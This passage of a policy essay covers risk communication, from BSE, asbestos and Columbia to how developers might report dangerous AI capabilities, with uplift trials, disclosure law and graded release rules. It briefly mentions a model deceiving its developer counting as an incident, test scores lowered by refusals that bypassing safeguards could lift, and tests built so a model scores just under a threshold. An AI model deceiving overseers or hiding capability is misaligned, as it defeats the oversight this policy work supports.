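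In terms of the break-even test, Southwood's group was describing a small probability, p, and a very large loss, L. At first the government acted on both. It had already banned the suspect cattle feed in 1988, and in November 1989 it went further than the group had asked by banning brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food.

The British government's public statements about BSE mostly emphasized the small probability that it would infect people. In May 1990 vets announced that a cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might cross between species. Within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the government's chief medical officer said that everyone could eat beef safely. This assurance depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned offal, but many people heard only that beef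 was safe.

The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, later examined these statements. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government did not conceal the growing evidence against the comparison with scrapie. But the government never told the public that scientists had come to think human infection more likely. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports both that the government "did not lie" and that it misled people. Both can be true, because ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing alarm.

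The reassurance also affected the people carrying out the precautions. The Independent reported that Phillips found many officials could see the risk objectively but felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen. Some slaughterhouses left pieces of spinal cord on carcasses. Feed mills let banned material get into cattle feed, and tens of thousands of cattle born after the feed ban caught the disease. Workers who believe a rule guards against an imaginary danger have little reason to follow it carefully. Reassurance can therefore lower e, the share of the loss that a rule prevents, even if the rule is strict.

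On 20 March 1996, Britain's health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and that BSE was the most likely cause. A week later, the European Union banned British beef exports worldwide. It began to ease the ban in June 1998 for certified herds in Northern Ireland, but did not ease it for the rest of the United Kingdom until August 1999. Britain barred cattle over 30 months old from the food supply and destroyed millions of them.

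These measures were enormous, but most of them are hard to call an overreaction given the evidence available in 1996. Nobody knew then how many people were incubating the disease. Some later forecasts exceeded 100,000 deaths, though the disease has killed 178 people in Britain so far.

The British ban on selling beef on the bone, which began in December 1997, is an example of overreaction. The government's scientific advisers had estimated a 5% chance that one person would catch variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, from such beef in the following year. The government could have published the estimate and let shoppers decide. But ministers had earlier wrongly called beef safe, which made it hard for the government to tell people that a small risk was acceptable. That complacency probably made the ban more likely, though nobody can show what a more trusted government would have done.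 The BSE Inquiry later recommended that advisers not water down risk assessments for fear of alarming the public.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and by the 1890s manufacturers were using it in more than 100 products. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces the early British warnings about it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the country's first female factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were demonstrably harming workers. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged particles like broken glass. Politicians and officials received her findings in an annual report, and nobody refuted them.

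In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had died after 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man had said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray had no other evidence for this, and the inquiry did not check. Murray also said he had heard that factories were now taking considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

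The historian Peter Bartrip disputes that this was knowing neglect. In *Too little, too late?* (1998), he argues that there was "no compelling medical or scientific evidence" before the late 1920s, and that critics have assembled scattered references in hindsight. He is right that officials had no proof in 1906, when they were hearing about many kinds of dust. The stronger criticism is that they did not investigate, although they could have traced the nine dead workers or followed the survivors' health at little cost.

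A belated government study in 1930 examined 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those with at least 20 years in the job, the share was 66% according to Gee and Greenberg and four-fifths according to Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018). Both figures are probably too low, because the study left out anyone who had already quit through illness.

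Rules on dust followed in 1931, along with medical checks and compensation. In one factory, the dust cleared enough for workers to see the clock on the wall for the first time. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not protect the builders, shipyard workers and insulation fitters who cut and sprayed the finished material and were often in greater danger. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the rules before 1969.

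Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so companies could easily answer any warning. A worker who developed lung cancer in 1955 might have started breathing the dust in 1930, and the company could reply that its factory was much cleaner now. Nobody could know whether the cleaner air of 1955 was safe until about 1980, and by then the company could give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001), a review of a history of the industry, notes that companies periodically declared the diseases a thing of the past.

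Healthy survivors also gave a misleading impression of the danger. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants told Gee, then a union safety adviser, about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. If 100 people start work at a factory and 40 die before they retire, only the other 60 can come to the party, and they may be quite well.

Asbestos was also familiar and useful. According to Prospect, people associated it with victory and safety after the Second World War, and builders put it into homes. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet called it "ludicrous" to ban asbestos in all circumstances, arguing that it could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos fireproofing did save lives, but the journal greatly underestimated how many people asbestos would kill, and doctors were not well placed to judge whether other materials could replace it.

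Some companies also tried to suppress the evidence. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those with at least 20 years of exposure had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop him from publishing, but he did so in 1955. By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that can follow only a few months of exposure. It appears about 40 years later on average, when the victims have moved to other jobs and towns. This is the attenuation that Kasperson and colleagues described, and Turner Brothers deliberately added to it by trying to block Doll's findings.

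One patient's story did more to tighten asbestos rules than many of the statistics. In 1982 Yorkshire Television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after a few months in an asbestos plant. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional, but the government responded by carrying out recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier, and then tightened the limits on dust. The evidence already supported stricter rules, so the emotional presentation helped to correct an underreaction.

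Britain's full ban on asbestos took effect in 1999, when asbestos was causing an estimated 3,000 cancer deaths a year there. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of 52,600 expected cases and saved 41 billion guilders. Greenpeace had an interest in a large figure, but the delay would have done great harm even if the true figures were a fraction of these.

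### The space shuttle Columbia

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the damaged edge of the wing. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had often hit shuttles before it struck Columbia in January 2003. A few months earlier, a piece had dented an electronics box on a shuttle booster. At the review before the next flight, engineers presented charts in which they claimed that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue. Officials objected and insisted on the label "accepted risk" to make clear that the danger was not zero. The next flight landed safely, and after that the more careful label made little difference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the review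 still encouraged people to assume in January that foam was not a threat to the shuttle.

The case for continuing to fly relied partly on 112 flights without dangerous foam damage, which were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if the risk were 2.6% per flight, 112 safe flights in a row would still occur 5% of the time.

After the strike on Columbia, the engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote on 21 January that without better images the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". He sent the request through his engineering department, and managers took it for an engineering preference rather than a mission need. Other requests went through unofficial channels, and the managers halted them all on 22 January. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, had already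 said there was not much anyone could do about damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis on slides. The best-known slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title referred to the choice of test models, but a busy manager could easily take it to mean that the damage would be less than predicted. The crucial comparison, between 1,920 cubic inches of foam and 3 cubic inches in the tests, appeared only in the last line. The foam was 640 times as large as anything the engineers had used to calibrate their model. Later analysis reduced this to about 400 times, still far outside the range used to calibrate it.

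Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, analysed the slide for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. He suggested replacing "Conservatism" in the title with "Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", whose meanings ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

The numbers on the slide fairly represented what the engineers knew at the time. The slide failed as a warning because its title was about the test, and readers had to work out that the test hardly applied to this accident. A system card could fail in the same way if its summary reported that a model had not completed a cyberattack, but only an appendix mentioned that testers had stopped after ten attempts.

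The famous slide cannot explain why managers refused the photographs, because they had refused them two days earlier. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but managers spent only three on the analysis in their meeting. The board blamed the foam as well as NASA's schedule pressure, weak safety offices and habits of communication. During the investigation, NASA officials kept giving the board slides instead of technical reports, and Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, remarked that its members were clearly tired of them.

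### How warnings lose their force

Southwood's group and Columbia's engineers both stated the important caveat, but other people dropped it as they shortened the message. Summaries usually keep only the most likely outcome. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 95% chance that a new disease is harmless and a 5% chance that it will kill 10,000 people. The most likely number of deaths is zero, but the average is 500. A minister who says that scientists expect no deaths reports the adviser's opinion accurately but leaves out the 5% risk, which is the whole case for precautions.

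Repetition then makes the summary sound better supported, so an availability cascade can spread calm. If a minister, a medical officer and a newspaper all say that beef is safe, the public hears three opinions, although all three may rest on one cautious paragraph by the same experts.

The most damaging response was to ask for proof of harm. Someone who will act only on proof is in effect waiting until p reaches perhaps 95%. The licensing rule in the earlier example was worth adopting at 1%, so a government that waited for proof would do nothing across almost the entire range in which it should act. The threshold is far lower still for a measure that takes little effort, such as asking the military for photographs. Columbia's engineers were also asked to show that they needed the photographs, which they could not do without the photographs themselves.

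The board proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that managers must prove an operation safe. This suits a decision about one spacecraft but would be unworkable as a general rule, because nobody can prove that beef or an AI model will never hurt anyone. Asking how likely the harm is, and what it would take to find out, avoids requiring proof of either safety or danger.

### Comparison with the cases of alarm

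Losing a caveat can alarm people as well as reassure them. At Three Mile Island, NRC staff recommended an evacuation because they had misunderstood where a helicopter took its radiation reading. Which caveats people lose depends on what they already expect, and managers of the Columbia shuttle mission expected good news.

In two of the alarms, people could also resolve their doubts fairly quickly. Biologists could do experiments under containment and then relax their rules, and programmers could set a computer's clock forward to see what failed. The effects of asbestos took decades to appear. If an exaggerated warning delays a product, its makers can usually release it later, but nobody could remove the fibres from workers' lungs. This is a reason to act earlier on slow and irreversible dangers, though not to accept every claim about them.

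The two sets of cases are also connected. The false reassurances about beef probably made British shoppers less willing to believe accurate ones about genetically modified food, so underreaction to a real danger may have contributed to a later overreaction.

Neither set of cases can show how often alarm or complacency is a mistake, because writers chose the cases after learning how they ended. Suppose officials play down 1,000 possible dangers and are right about 990 of them. A historian who studies only the ten disasters will find false reassurance every time. People remember the four alarms partly because the feared disaster never came, so that set has the opposite bias. The count of alleged false alarms was also selective.

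These histories also can't isolate the effect of presentation. Nobody knows how many misleading slides NASA's managers read before flights that landed safely, or whether a clear slide would have changed their minds. A fairer study would list warnings made before the outcomes were known, then follow all of them. Deane's 1898 report would be a good starting point, because she named three other trades besides asbestos.

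## Which communication practices support proportionate oversight

Nobody seems to have tested whether any way of announcing a dangerous AI capability leads to better regulation. Researchers have tested some promising practices, but on other topics. The evidence for the rest is only a few cases or an analogy.

| Practice | Evidence for it | Main cost | Error it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
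| Report uplift as well as test scores | A large trial in which the two diverged | Slow, expensive trials with people | Mostly overreaction |
| Give numbers and ranges | Large experiments on other subjects | Readers may ignore how wide a range is | Both |
| Let outsiders check the claim | A few AI cases | Some delay, and access for the checkers | Both |
| Pair the warning with a useful action | Many experiments, mostly on health | It can also promote a bad action | Underreaction |
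| Tell defenders before the public | Analogy with software flaws | Secrecy may last too long | Underreaction |
| Fix graded responses in advance | Analogy with older technologies | The thresholds may be wrong or vague | Both |

### Uplift and test scores

By 2025 the best AI models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the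 usual safety filters. The other 76 had no AI.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Someone who knew only the test scores would probably have expected the group with the models to do much better. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with the models and 12% without. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

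The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of a participant's odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

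A journalist could write two opposite stories from this trial without stating anything false. One could say that slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. The other could say that, among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before the trial began, so readers can see that they did not choose it to suit the results.

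In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as people's performance with a model divided by their performance with conventional tools. They object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend that researchers instead decide in advance how much uplift would be dangerous, then show that the true figure is probably lower. The novice trial's plausible range ends at 2.62, which is reassuring if the limit is a fivefold improvement, one limit they mention, but not if a doubling would be dangerous. Officials need to see that range to argue about which limit is right.

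The ratio can mislead when the baseline is close to zero. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person in 1,000 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues think such a result deserves the highest scrutiny, but in a small trial it could come from one lucky participant. A report should therefore give the success rates as well as the ratio.

Officials also need each new model compared with two baselines, the tools of a fixed year and the tools available today. The first comparison shows growth that builds up over several releases. If each new model makes people 30% more successful than the previous one did, every release looks minor, but after five releases people are 3.7 times as successful as they were at the start (1.3^5). The second comparison shows what restricting the new model would achieve, since attackers can use today's tools anyway.

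The main drawback of uplift trials is that they are slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended, and by then companies had released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using older trials to predict a new model's uplift from its test scores, and repeating the trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. That seems sensible, though the novice trial showed how badly people can predict uplift from scores.

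### Ranges and vague caveats

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found little reason to worry when the uncertainty is expressed in numbers. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

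The vague sentence cut the average score for trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51. The range cut it only to 4.31, a drop that could have been due to chance, and left trust in the report's writers unchanged. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. However, the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 8–20% of participants took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, although more took it as a sign of honesty and competence.

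A bigger problem is that people may not notice how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants in their second experiment and doubled it for others, which made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Such readers might treat "0.1% to 10%" much like "2% to 3%". The licensing rule in the earlier example breaks even at 1%, so only the second range settles whether the rule is worth having. A developer should therefore add a sentence explaining what each end of the range would mean for the decision.

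These experiments were about facts that are measurable in principle, such as the number of tigers. They support giving a range for a test result. Giving a range for the chance of a future disaster is a reasonable extension, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Outside checks and fuller reports

The best case for independent checking is the encryption result of November 2026, which a panel of cryptographers assessed in advance. Cryptography is unusually easy to check, but the panel's verdict was well worth the two weeks' notice. Outside checking is much less useful if the developer picks only friendly experts or can stop them from publishing a disagreement.

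Other outsiders have to rely on the developer's own report, which often omits basic facts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard of 28 questions for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though some questions apply only to certain kinds of test. They cover the threat the test is meant to measure, how testers built and graded it, how they got the best performance from the model, how the model performed compared with people or other baselines, and how the developer interpreted the results.

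To make overclaiming harder, a developer should state what result would show that a model has or lacks a capability, how many times it ran the test, and how long its staff had to consider the results before release. It should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean. Finally, it should say whether the safeguards were on during the test. If they were, a low score may show only that the model refused to answer, and someone who got around the safeguards might find the model much more capable.

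Small changes to a test can also make scores hard to compare. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone who compared the score with results from the original version would have underestimated the model.

STREAM covers only how well developers report a test, so a company could report a bad test perfectly. It also doesn't yet cover hacking, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which shows that outsiders can use it as a checklist. Whether fuller reports lead to better decisions is unknown. The 28 answers could hide an alarming result as thoroughly as Columbia's slide did, so the most important result still has to come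 first.

### Warnings with something to do

"Fear appeals" warn people that they will suffer unless they follow some advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found that, on average, these warnings shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 61% of it. The warnings worked better when they also assured people that they could follow the advice or that it would help.

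*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found an average effect of 0.35 when the message included an assurance that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference.

This evidence applies to AI mostly by analogy. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, such as smoking or cancer. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, which are closer to AI policy, the average effect was only 0.06. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

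The analogy fits a hospital's IT staff who learn that a model can exploit a flaw and that an update will fix it, because they can install the update. A voter can do much less. A legislator needs a specific problem to solve. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico in 2024 that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate, because he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

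This practice also carries a risk. Researchers counted a fear appeal as successful if people followed the advice, whether or not the advice was proportionate. A frightening message with a promise that a ban will work might persuade people just as well as one with a recommendation to update. Whoever issues the warning should therefore explain the drawbacks of the recommended action as well as what it would prevent.

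### Who should hear first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to adapt the private reporting of software flaws to dangerous AI capabilities. A developer, outside tester or independent researcher who finds a capability reports it to a coordinator, ideally a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm, so that they have as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

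O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that developers discover, partway through training, is far better than its predecessors at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, and the federal cybersecurity agency confirms the result. The developer then tightens its security and helps agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks do little damage. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview, but publicly announced the model's abilities before most of the repairs were made.

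The analogy with software is weaker for other dangers, such as a model's ability to help people build weapons. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, there is little reason to keep it secret, but nobody can issue a fix for this ability, so it is unclear when to tell the public about it.

The case against secrecy is that the people who learn of a danger first often have reasons to keep quiet. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Officials can also withhold bad news, as the British government did when scientists became more worried about BSE. If only a few people see the evidence, nobody else can catch their mistakes, and most legislators can't use it. Partial secrecy can also cause alarm, as it did when US agencies revealed that they knew of encryption problems but wouldn't describe them.

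Full openness is dangerous because an attacker can use a method the day it is published, while defenders may need months to protect themselves, and nobody can take the information back. Even if the method is withheld, criminals can learn what to try from an announcement that a model is good at a particular attack.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by separating the evidence for a capability from instructions for using it. To judge a claim, an official mostly needs the number of attempts, the success rate, the baseline and the name of whoever checked the test, and these details seldom help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and including the third party's statement about them in the public report.

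A deadline would help stop temporary secrecy from becoming permanent. CERT/CC normally discloses software flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. An AI coordinator would probably need longer for some dangers, but it could at least be required to justify each extension.

### What developers must now disclose

California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025 (text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's most important duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

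Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code requires signatories to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

| | What the public sees | What only officials see |
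| --- | --- | --- |
| California | The developer's safety framework, and a report at each release that summarises its tests for catastrophic risk and the role of outsiders | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, usually every three months, and reports of serious incidents |
| European Union | A summary of the training data, and summaries of the safety documents where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework, a safety report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |

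California law requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may redact public documents to protect security or trade secrets, but must explain why as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban could apply to exaggeration as well as false reassurance.

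The California law roughly accounts for uplift by excluding risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore appears to leave out a model that helps a criminal write exploits.

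The law also doesn't create the early warning that O'Brien and colleagues want. An "incident" generally involves actual harm or a model deceiving its developer, so discovering a dangerous capability in a test doesn't count. The developer may have to mention the discovery in its next confidential summary, but it doesn't have to disclose it publicly before releasing the model. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the law would have made the assessments of internal models public. Amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is not much for a company with billions in revenue.

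California's approach lets journalists and rival experts compare developers' claims. The European approach gives a regulator more detail but leaves the public more dependent on that regulator. Neither requires developers to describe their results in terms ordinary readers can follow.

### Responses fixed in advance

If a developer or government decides beforehand what it will do at each level of danger, its response depends less on how frightening the announcement of a new capability is. Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 AI companies' frameworks for such plans and found most of them vague. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining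 how much risk it would accept.

The scores depend partly on the reviewers' idea of a good framework, and companies have since revised some of these documents. A company may also behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Still, outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a promise to consider something.

A more useful plan would match each result with a response and say what would end it. This invented version uses the upper end of the plausible range for uplift:

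| Upper end of the range | Response | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | General release | A higher result in a later test |
| 2 to 5 | Vetted users only, for 90 days, while outsiders run a larger test | A result below 2 allows general release |
| Above 5 | Testers only, with immediate notice to the government | Independent tests that find less uplift |

The plausible range for the models in the novice trial ends at 2.62, so they would get the middle response. Basing the response on the upper end of the range means that poor evidence leads to caution. This gives developers a reason to run larger trials, since more data usually narrows the range. Some harmless models would face a short delay.

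The support for this approach is only historical. The graded rules from Asilomar loosened as evidence came in, whereas the colour-coded terrorism alert, which had no end date, stayed at yellow or above. Thresholds can also be wrong, and a developer may design its tests so that its model scores just below one. Some decisions don't suit a reversible plan. A developer can't get back the copies of a model that people have downloaded, so it needs stronger evidence before allowing downloads.

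### Rewriting "too dangerous to release"

Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "New AI too dangerous to release, say makers". The developer and its model are invented, but the evidence is the same as in the novice trial. The developer could have published this notice instead:

> We are limiting Model X to vetted laboratories for 90 days. It did not clearly help beginners make a virus in our trial, but the trial was too small to rule out substantial help, and such help with a dangerous virus could lead to many deaths. Four of 77 people with the model completed the main tasks, using a harmless virus, as did five of 76 people who had only the internet. Across all the tasks, we estimate that the model made success 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.6. We supplied the laboratory and materials and turned off the safety filters, so the trial may overstate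 the danger. We did not test experts or give anyone more than eight weeks, so it may also understate it. The staff who scored the results did not know who had used the model. No outside group has repeated the trial. We paid for it, and we profit if customers think the model is powerful or safe. We ask the government's AI institute, which has the details we have left out, to run a larger trial within 90 days. If the upper end of the new range is below 2, we will release the model to everyone.

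The headline presents a decision as a finding about the model. The notice states the decision and the finding separately, so a reader can accept the finding and still think the restriction is too strict or too weak. It also contains a request that an official can grant or refuse.

Journalists will shorten any notice, so the first two sentences contain the result, the uncertainty and the decision. A fair headline would be "AI firm limits model until larger trial shows whether it helps make viruses". It is duller than the original headline, which some editors would no doubt prefer.

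The notice doesn't give the probability of a disaster, because the trial can't supply one. Officials would still have to estimate that separately.

### Could calm wording cause underreaction?

If a developer leaves possible deaths out of a warning to sound measured, it may get a weaker response than the danger deserves. In the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, frightening messages were generally more persuasive than messages with little or no fear. Similarly, a television documentary led Britain to tighten its asbestos rules.

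But beyond a moderate level, more fear does not seem to increase the effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues also examined 21 comparisons between highly and moderately frightening messages and found a difference of −0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). That interval allows for a modest effect in either direction, and the messages weren't about AI. Still, the result suggests that a developer can state the worst plausible outcome plainly, as the notice does, and lose little by leaving out apocalyptic language.

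The British ministers who called beef safe erred by leaving out the small chance that it was deadly, not by speaking calmly. A calm notice avoids this mistake if it includes the worse outcomes in the range of possibilities.

Calm wording is also safer where a rule already specifies the response to a result, because the restriction then takes effect even if the notice attracts little attention. Where no such rule exists, someone has to persuade officials to act, and a vivid true story may be justified if it comes with an estimate of how likely such an event is. Some findings also warrant urgent language, such as "install this tonight" when criminals are already using a model to exploit a software flaw and an update is available.
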